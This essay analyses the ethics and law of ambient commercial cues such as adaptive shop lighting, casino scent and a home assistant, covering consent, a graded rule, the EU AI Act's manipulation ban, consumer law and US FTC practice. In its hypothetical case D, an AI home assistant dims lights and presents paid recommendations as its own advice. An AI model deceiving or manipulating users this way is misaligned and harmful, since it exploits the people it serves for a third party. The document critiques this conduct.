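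City of Calgary's *Digital Trust for Places & Routines (DTPR) Pilot* compares the standard to a nutrition label. Each sign states the technology's type and purpose, and has a code that people can scan to read more or send questions. Helpful Places' *A Guide to the Digital Trust for Places and Routines (DTPR)* includes an example from Sydney Olympic Park that is close to the sensing half of case C, because the technology there analyses the sentiment of crowds.

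These signs would have been a clear improvement on Stratumseind, but they mainly describe technology that collects data. In case C, the camera collects the data and the lamp influences shoppers. A shop could put up an accurate sign about the camera, give the purpose as "customer experience", and leave shoppers unaware that the lights were part of it.

Signs also help only if somebody puts them up. Eindhoven created a voluntary register of sensors, but a year later no public body or company had completed its entry.

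### Scent and music in casinos

Casinos are a harder test because some customers have trouble stopping. In 1995, the neurologist Alan Hirsch published the best-known study of scent and gambling. Over one weekend, he scented two areas of slot machines in a Las Vegas casino, each with a different pleasant smell, and left a third area alone. In one scented area, people bet about 45% more than on the weekends before and after. The other scent had no significant effect.

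A single weekend in one part of one casino is weak evidence for a 45% effect, because a few heavy gamblers choosing those machines could have produced much of it. Air Aroma's sales page, *Casinos and Gambling Scenting*, still cites the study, but gives the figure as 48%. The company promises that the right fragrance will encourage players to "relax, stay longer and spend more", and that its equipment is hidden from sight.

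Hancock's 2009 thesis, *The Efficacy of fragrance use for enhancing the slot machine gaming*, used more data, with 253 machines and two and a half months of earlier records for comparison. People bet more when a fragrance was present, and two of the four fragrances had a significant effect on their own. This is better evidence than Hirsch's, but machines in the same room share air and customers, so they aren't 253 separate tests.

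Experiments on how music and light affect gambling have been small and were done on computers in laboratories. In 2007 Laura Dixon and colleagues found that people playing roulette bet faster with fast music, but didn't bet more money. In 2010 Jenny Spenwyn and colleagues found that people bet fastest when fast music was combined with red light. In 2014 Rune Mentzoni and colleagues reported that fast music sped up each bet, while slow music led people to place more bets overall. These results don't show which music would raise a casino's takings.

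Pace may still matter more in a casino than in a supermarket, because the house expects to win a share of every bet. On a roulette wheel with a single zero, that share is 2.7%. Someone who bets $5 on each of 40 spins an hour loses $5.40 an hour on average. At 60 spins, they lose $8.10 without raising their stake.

People may not consent to every cue a casino uses, even though everyone knows that casinos want their money. Kaplan (2010), in *Criticized Vegas resort stops pumping scents into casino*, writes that control in a casino "is an illusion" and that customers have to put up with missing clocks and free drinks. But the Palms resort spent $3,200 on a trial of a teakwood scent and dropped it after criticism.

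People with a gambling problem may tick any box that lets them keep playing, so their agreement at the slot machine means very little. Many casinos run self-exclusion schemes, which let people ask the casino, while they are calm, to keep them out later when they may be less able to stop themselves.

An adult without a gambling problem can reasonably enjoy a casino that smells of teakwood, and a sign at the door is enough disclosure for that. But no notice or consent form makes it acceptable for a controller to adjust the scent to keep people playing. The easiest people to keep playing are often those already struggling to stop, so the system would tend to learn from them and work best on them.

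### Whether a shop has to ask at all

A shopkeeper might reply that nobody asks customers for permission to paint a wall. People expect a shop to look, smell and sound the way its owner wants, and they know the owner wants them to buy something. Every shop needs some kind of lighting, the effects are small, and customers who dislike the place can leave. Constant requests for consent would also annoy people, who would soon stop reading them.

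This is convincing for cases A and B but less so for case C, because people expect a shop to give them roughly the same room as everyone else. They can judge that room for themselves, and a friend can warn them about the music, but nobody can warn them about a light that appears only when they look tired. People also can't leave because of something they don't know about. Critics of the Palms could complain only because they had heard about the scent.

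Those who want opt-in would say that the store system uses shoppers' own information against them. A salesman who overhears a customer say she is too exhausted to try another shop, and then raises the price, is treating her unfairly, even though she knew he wanted to sell her something. If the owner in case C believes that shoppers would be happy with the system, he can ask them, and if he would rather not, he probably suspects that they would object.

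This is a good argument against using people's weaknesses, but getting someone to spend more isn't always against their interest. And because people in an aisle can't opt in one at a time, requiring opt-in consent would in effect ban systems like C in shared spaces. Supporters of the requirement could accept that, since the shop could still choose good fixed lighting.

Surveys suggest that people care a lot about who benefits. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults thought it acceptable for the police to use facial recognition to look for threats in public places, but only 15% thought it acceptable for advertisers to use it to see how people respond to public displays. Van Zoonen (2016) likewise argues that people's concerns about smart cities depend on the kind of data and what it is used for. But these findings are about cameras and data, and people might object less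 to ambient cues from a device such as a lamp.

Probably few people would opt in to case C. Kayanadath cites a study by Marko Saric in which over 90% of a website's visitors did not consent to tracking when the banner gave them a legally valid choice. Saric had an interest in the result because he co-founded a company that sells web analytics without cookies. Many of the visitors may also have just wanted to read the page. Still, a shop owner shouldn't assume that customers approve just because they don't object.

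### A graded rule

Neither position works for every case, so it makes sense to require more of some systems than of others. Four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Whose goal does the system serve?
2. Does it tailor the cue to individuals?
3. Can people leave or override it?
4. How serious is the decision it affects?

The owner's description of the goal isn't reliable, since an owner can say that almost any system improves comfort. It is better to judge the goal by the number the controller is set to increase, such as sales.

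The answers shouldn't cancel out. A cheap purchase doesn't make up for the fact that someone is stuck in the room, and a clearly marked exit doesn't make it acceptable to push people into debt. The rule therefore has four levels:

- If the cue is fixed, people can leave and little is at stake, the owner needs only to answer honestly when someone asks.
- If the system senses people and adapts to them as a group, or people can't easily leave, it needs a clear notice.
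- If it adapts to individuals or operates in their homes, it needs opt-in and a working override.
- If it pursues someone else's profit from gambling, borrowing or anything else that can do serious harm, the owner shouldn't use it even with consent.

| Case | Whose goal | Tailored to individuals? | Leave or override? | How serious? | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow music | The shop's | No | Can leave | Low | An honest answer |
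| B: French music | The shop's | No | Can leave | Low | An honest answer |
| C: store system | The shop's | To whoever is present | Can leave, if they know | Usually low | Notice, with limits |
| D: home assistant | The seller's | Yes | Only if they notice | Varies | Opt-in and override; never for loans |
| Thermostat programme | Shared | To each home | Usually | Low, except in dangerous heat | Opt-in, override and a reminder before any lock |
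| Stratumseind lights | The city's and the bars' | No | Can leave | Moderate | Notice and council approval |
| Casino scent that adapts to keep people playing | The casino's | Possibly | Hard for some | High | Don't use it |

Case C is the least comfortable result because the same system can be fairly impersonal at noon and very personal at closing time, when there may be only one shopper in the aisle. The rule would then require opt-in, which the shop has no practical way to get. As a simple safeguard, the system could return to fixed lighting when fewer than, say, ten people are in an area. Ten is arbitrary, and a tired shopper in a larger crowd might still have grounds to complain, but the safeguard would at least stop the system from singling people out.

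The same decision can be more serious for some people than for others. Having a whisky, for example, is a more serious decision for someone with a drinking problem. People shouldn't have to disclose that problem to get ordinary lighting, so the owner should leave alcohol out of the system for everyone.

In case D, agreement to the assistant's general terms isn't enough. The company should ask about the lighting separately, name the seller who is paying, and leave the feature off until every adult in the home has agreed. It should also turn the feature off when there are guests. Some households might agree in return for a discount, as Xcel's customers did.

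### A notice for case C

Many shops would prefer a sign along the lines of "We use smart technology to improve your visit". The Rathenau Institute gives a worse example of vague language, in which someone had described microphones in a public place as "explosion sensors". A useful notice for case C would be more like this:

> The lights and scent in this shop change automatically to increase sales. Cameras estimate how many people are in each aisle, how old they are and how long they stop. A computer uses this to choose the lighting and scent, then checks the tills to see whether people bought more. The system does not identify you, and we do not keep the pictures. In our last test, customers spent about 1% more with this system than with ordinary lighting and no scent. A blue lamp above an aisle means the system is on. We never use it for alcohol, and we turn it off from 9 to 11 every morning.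 If the light or scent bothers you, you can ask any member of staff to switch it off.

The purpose comes first because people are least likely to guess it. The 1% is invented, but a real shop could get its own figure from a trial against fixed lighting. Owners may not want to publish that figure. It would reassure some shoppers and annoy others, but both groups would better understand how the lighting affects them.

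The notice may not make the lights less effective, since the evidence on whether warnings weaken such influences is mixed. But it would still let someone who objects to the lights shop at half past nine.

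## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

A shop in the European Union that ran the store system in case C would already have to publish part of that notice, because its cameras collect data about people. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mainly determines whether the shop could run the system at all. Article 5 bans some uses of AI, including harmful manipulation. The ban is narrower than it sounds, and lighting that gets people to spend 1% more on groceries almost certainly falls outside it.

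### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
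5. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means.

Cases A and B don't meet the first condition, because a manager with a playlist isn't an AI system. The system in case C uses AI, at least to guess shoppers' ages from camera images. The ban applies to both the supplier of such a system and the shop that uses it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a supermarket chain with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €700 million.

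The ban has applied since February 2025, and a 2026 revision of the Act kept it in place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the revision by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved it later in June. The revision postponed some other duties and added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists manipulation first among the nine prohibited practices.

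National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone can complain to them. None appears to have announced a penalty for manipulation so far. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a case unrelated to shops as the first test of the rules.

### Which techniques count

Most of the European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are cues that people can't consciously perceive, such as images flashed too quickly to see or words hidden under other sounds. The Commission mentions audio, visual and tactile cues but not smell, though a scent too faint to notice would presumably count. Ordinary shop music and visibly dim light are not subliminal in this sense.

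They could still be purposefully manipulative. The guidelines use this term for techniques that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or a situation that makes them easier to influence. One example is "sensory manipulation", in which an AI system uses background audio or images to alter people's moods, for instance by making them anxious, until they come to significant harm. This is the guidelines' closest example to an ambient cue. None of their examples involves a system manipulating people through the light, scent or temperature of a room.

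An older Commission example did involve physical surroundings. When the Commission presented its first draft of the Act in 2021, it described a hypothetical inaudible sound, played in truck drivers' cabs, that pushed them to drive longer than was safe. AI would search for the most effective frequency, which makes this an adaptive controller using an ambient cue. The harm would be a crash, which is much easier to call significant than an extra bottle of wine.

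Manipulation can break the ban even if nobody intended it. The European Commission says that the ban also covers manipulative techniques a system learns by itself. So if the algorithm in case C learned that dim light works best on people who are too tired to compare prices, the owner couldn't avoid the ban by arguing that no human had thought of it. Incidental manipulation is exempt, but only if the supplier took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was likely.

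Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. A lamp doesn't usually give any information, but the assistant in case D would give misleading information if it presented a paid suggestion as its own advice.

### Where persuasion ends

Advertising is not manipulative in itself under the Act, even when AI tailors it to a person's preferences. The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims and respectful of people's ability to decide. In its view, a system that reads customers' emotions is persuasive if it does so with their knowledge to give them better service, but manipulative if it does so secretly to offer more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

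Case C resembles the second system if it adjusts the light when shoppers look tired. A clear notice would make it more like the first. The guidelines encourage companies to explain their systems and give people some control, and they accept subliminal techniques in a language-learning program if the learner has freely agreed to them.

A notice isn't a complete defence, though. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the ban also covers people who know about a technique but can't resist it. For most ambient cues, nobody has tested whether people can resist one they know about, so a regulator would have trouble proving whether they can.

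### A distorted decision

For a technique to be prohibited, the European Commission expects it to have a substantial effect on people's ability to decide. A regulator would normally ask how the technique affects an average member of the group it targets. A cue that raises average spending by 15 cents a visit would probably fall short of that threshold, unless it affects some people more seriously.

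If the whole increase comes from the one shopper in 100 who buys whisky, the average shopper's judgement isn't impaired. The guidelines allow regulators to look at particular individuals instead when the average isn't informative, for example because the manipulation is closely tailored. This exception would fit case D better than case C, because the store system in case D tailors the light to whoever is in the aisle.

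Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour, which is a surprisingly high standard. Hardly any shoppers in case C would know this without a sign, and many still wouldn't know it if there were one.

A regulator only needs to show that the effect is likely, and can use information about how the system has worked in practice. The best source would probably be the owner's records, because a controller that compares sales under different lighting produces evidence that it changes what people buy.

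### Significant harm

The ban doesn't cover most ordinary commercial influence because it requires significant harm, which can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. A 1% rise in spending costs a regular shopper about $16 a year, which is not significant under any plausible reading.

The law is less clear when a small loss falls on many people. A chain of 500 stores might take in an extra $65 million a year from the same 1%. The European Commission says the number of people affected is relevant, but the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". On that reading, millions of trivial losses don't add up to a significant harm, though scale can make a serious harm worse. A court could disagree, since the Act also refers to harm to a "group of persons".

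Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the 2021 draft on this point, arguing that harm from manipulation can build up without any single event being serious enough to cross a threshold. The final guidelines partly address this by counting cumulative effects. That helps someone who overspends every week, although it doesn't help when a million people each overspend once.

The harm condition is easier to meet if the whisky buyer is trying to stop drinking. A relapse can do lasting damage, and the guidelines give extra weight to harm that is hard to reverse and to people who are especially vulnerable. The regulator would also consider whether the owner could reasonably have foreseen the harm. An owner who has never looked at who buys the whisky might say no, although it is predictable that some buyers have a drinking problem. The owner can't use that excuse after reading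 a report that the same few customers come back every Friday.

A casino that lets AI adjust scent to keep people gambling would be a more promising target for a regulator than any of the four cases, because gambling losses can be large and the risk of addiction is well known. The regulator would still have to show that the scent works, and the evidence for that is weak.

### Should "subliminal" mean more?

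The 2021 draft banned only subliminal techniques, and only if they caused physical or psychological harm. Critics objected that "subliminal" was too narrow, since people can see and hear much of what they fear from AI. In 2023 Juan Pablo Bermúdez and colleagues proposed a wider definition, under which a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions or values.

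This would cover some music that people can hear. If an AI system picked the slow songs in case A, shoppers would hear them without realising that the tempo was meant to slow them down.

The European Commission has adopted very similar wording, which makes its position hard to determine. Most of its examples fit the narrow meaning, but they also include altering people's sense of time, which might cover slow music or anything that keeps gamblers from noticing how late it is.

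The case for defining "subliminal" narrowly is that people rarely know how anything influences them. Few shoppers could explain how a window display or a price of $4.99 affects their judgement, and it would be absurd to call every shop window subliminal. Companies also need to know in advance what is illegal, which is difficult if it depends on what customers notice. The Commission says the bans in Article 5 should be read narrowly because they carry the highest fines. Ordinary consumer law can deal with milder cases.

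Supporters of the wider definition can reply that the other conditions already keep the shop window legal, because it doesn't cause significant harm. That seems right, but it also makes the definition less important. The final Act added purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, so a cue doesn't have to be subliminal to break the ban. A cue that raised grocery sales by 1% would be legal under either definition. The definition would matter in a case like the casino's, where serious harm is plausible and the owner insists that the scent was only meant to make the place pleasant.

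### Exploiting people's circumstances

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". The ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. But a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, since these people may already be less able to make one.

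Tiredness isn't on the list, and neither is loneliness, which the European Commission excludes because it can happen to anyone. A recovering drinker might count as disabled if the addiction amounts to a long-term impairment, but that is uncertain. A drinker who doesn't count as disabled would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

Debt can count as significant harm, which matters for case D. If the assistant dims the lights and then suggests a $2,000 sofa on three years' credit at 20% interest, the sofa would cost the family about $2,680 in total. A well-off family might only regret the purchase, but it could well be significant harm to a family that is already over-indebted. The guidelines give a similar example of an algorithm that aims ads for predatory loans at people in poor areas who are in serious financial difficulty. If the assistant chose the family because of its debts,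 the company would be at real risk of breaking the ban.

### Cameras that guess moods and ages

The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In a shop, this ban covers staff but not customers. The European Commission says that a supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy. It says the supermarket may use them to spot a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, as long as it doesn't track employees and has enough safeguards. A store system that reads shoppers' moods would therefore have to exclude staff.

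Under Article 50(3), shops must tell customers when they use emotion recognition on them. The same duty applies to systems that sort people into categories by their biometric data, which probably includes guessing their ages from their faces. Emotion recognition also counts as high-risk, which brings stricter rules, including on testing and human oversight. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for those rules.

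A system that detects tiredness may fall outside the Act's emotion rules, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain, rather than an emotion. This makes sense for a device that tells a truck driver to take a break, but the wording also seems to cover one that waits until a shopper is exhausted and then dims the lights, where the exclusion makes less sense.

Data protection law fills part of this gap. In guidance from 2020, the EU's data protection authorities considered a shop that uses cameras to estimate customers' age and sex and picks advertisements accordingly. They concluded that the strict rules for biometric data don't apply if the system only classifies people and creates no template that could identify them. The shop still needs a legal basis for using the images and must tell people the purpose. An earlier group of the same authorities said in 2013 that "improving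 users' experience" is usually too vague a purpose, so a sign that says a camera is there for "customer experience" would probably fail too.

But a shop can avoid most of this by collecting less. A beam across the door can count people without recording anything about them, and the tills can report total sales. A bandit algorithm could learn from those two numbers which light sells more wine, and data protection law would barely apply. This is better for shoppers' privacy, but the light can influence them just as much.

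Homes have stronger protection. Under EU privacy rules, a company generally needs consent to read information from a device in someone's home, unless it needs the information for a service the person asked for. For example, a family's request for a weather forecast doesn't cover reading information to predict when they are most likely to buy a sofa, so the company would generally need their consent for that.

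### Unfair commercial practices

EU consumer law applies whether or not a business uses AI, and it does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort an average consumer's economic behaviour. The AI Act's language about impairing an informed decision comes from this directive.

Slow music and French accordions are very unlikely to break it. Honest shopkeepers often play music, and the law assumes a reasonably observant consumer who knows that shops want to sell things. As the European Commission notes, the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. That makes a complaint about case C more plausible if the system targets people who are too tired to check prices, though the regulator would still have to show that the light makes an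 appreciable difference.

Case D is probably the clearest breach of EU law of the four, and it would be a breach even in bright light. A business can commit a misleading omission by hiding the commercial purpose of what it is doing, if this is likely to affect what people buy. An assistant that recommends a product without revealing that the seller paid for the recommendation fits this description well.

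In November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban design that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches. The ban would cover only "online interfaces", which would include the assistant's app and might include its voice, but almost certainly not a lamp over a supermarket aisle.

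The proposal would also broaden who counts as vulnerable. The present wording lists infirmity, age and credulity, and the new wording would add any "misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, and perhaps a struggle to stay sober, but tiredness after a long day at work probably would not.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the Act's title is misleading, because its general rules would also apply offline. The Commission could add new digital tricks to the blacklist of banned practices by itself, but adding a trick used in a physical shop would require new legislation. They criticise this difference, which matters for ambient cues, and would let the Commission update the whole list. That seems sensible when the same software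 can run a website and a lighting system.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. She is writing about online services, but her objection is even stronger for a room, because a shopper has no settings menu for the lights. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal's text, and the rules would apply only a year after they come into force.

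### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The nearest thing is the power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, to act against unfair or deceptive practices.

Deception is the easier claim to prove. The FTC has to show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. In case D, hiding the seller's payment would probably qualify. In case C, the shop is at more risk if it makes a statement than if it stays silent. In 2015 the FTC settled with Nomi Technologies, which tracked shoppers' phones in stores. Nomi had promised that people could opt out in the stores, but they couldn't. The FTC would have had a much weaker case if Nomi had promised nothing.

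To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. This differs from the European guidelines, since the $65 million from 500 stores could in principle count as a single injury.

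The case would still be difficult. Shoppers can hardly avoid an influence they don't know about, which helps the FTC. But shoppers get groceries for their money, so the injury is much smaller than $65 million, and the shop would argue that customers enjoy the lighting.

The FTC has acted against harmful sensing in shops. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, leading staff to follow some of them or tell them to leave. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. The harm in that case was humiliating and much more obvious than a slightly larger grocery bill.

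Some states and cities regulate the sensors directly. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 or more. Since 2021, New York City has required shops that collect customers' biometric data to post a sign. That same year, Portland, Oregon, banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

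These laws are mostly about identifying people. A federal appeals court decided in 2024, in a case against Meta, that the Illinois law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. A camera that estimates a shopper's age and then deletes the face data may therefore need neither consent nor a sign. New York State requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, but there is no such rule for using it to set the lighting.

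### The four cases in law

| Case | AI Act ban on manipulation | Other EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow music | Doesn't apply without AI | Almost certainly legal | Almost certainly legal |
| B: French music | Doesn't apply without AI | Almost certainly legal | Almost certainly legal |
| C: store system | Probably legal for groceries; at risk if it foreseeably harms problem drinkers | Must tell people about cameras that guess age or mood; could be unfair if it exploits tired shoppers | Probably legal if the shop keeps its promises; local rules may apply if it identifies people |
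| D: home assistant | Probably legal for small purchases; at risk for harmful debt | Illegal if it hides the payment; needs consent to use data from the home for sales | Probably deceptive if it hides the payment |

In case D, a company could remove the clearest legal problem by having the assistant announce that the seller is paying for the suggestion. It could then keep dimming the lights without disclosing that it does so. European regulators could still object that the lighting is unfair, but they would have to show that it changes what people buy, and no published experiment has tested that in a home.
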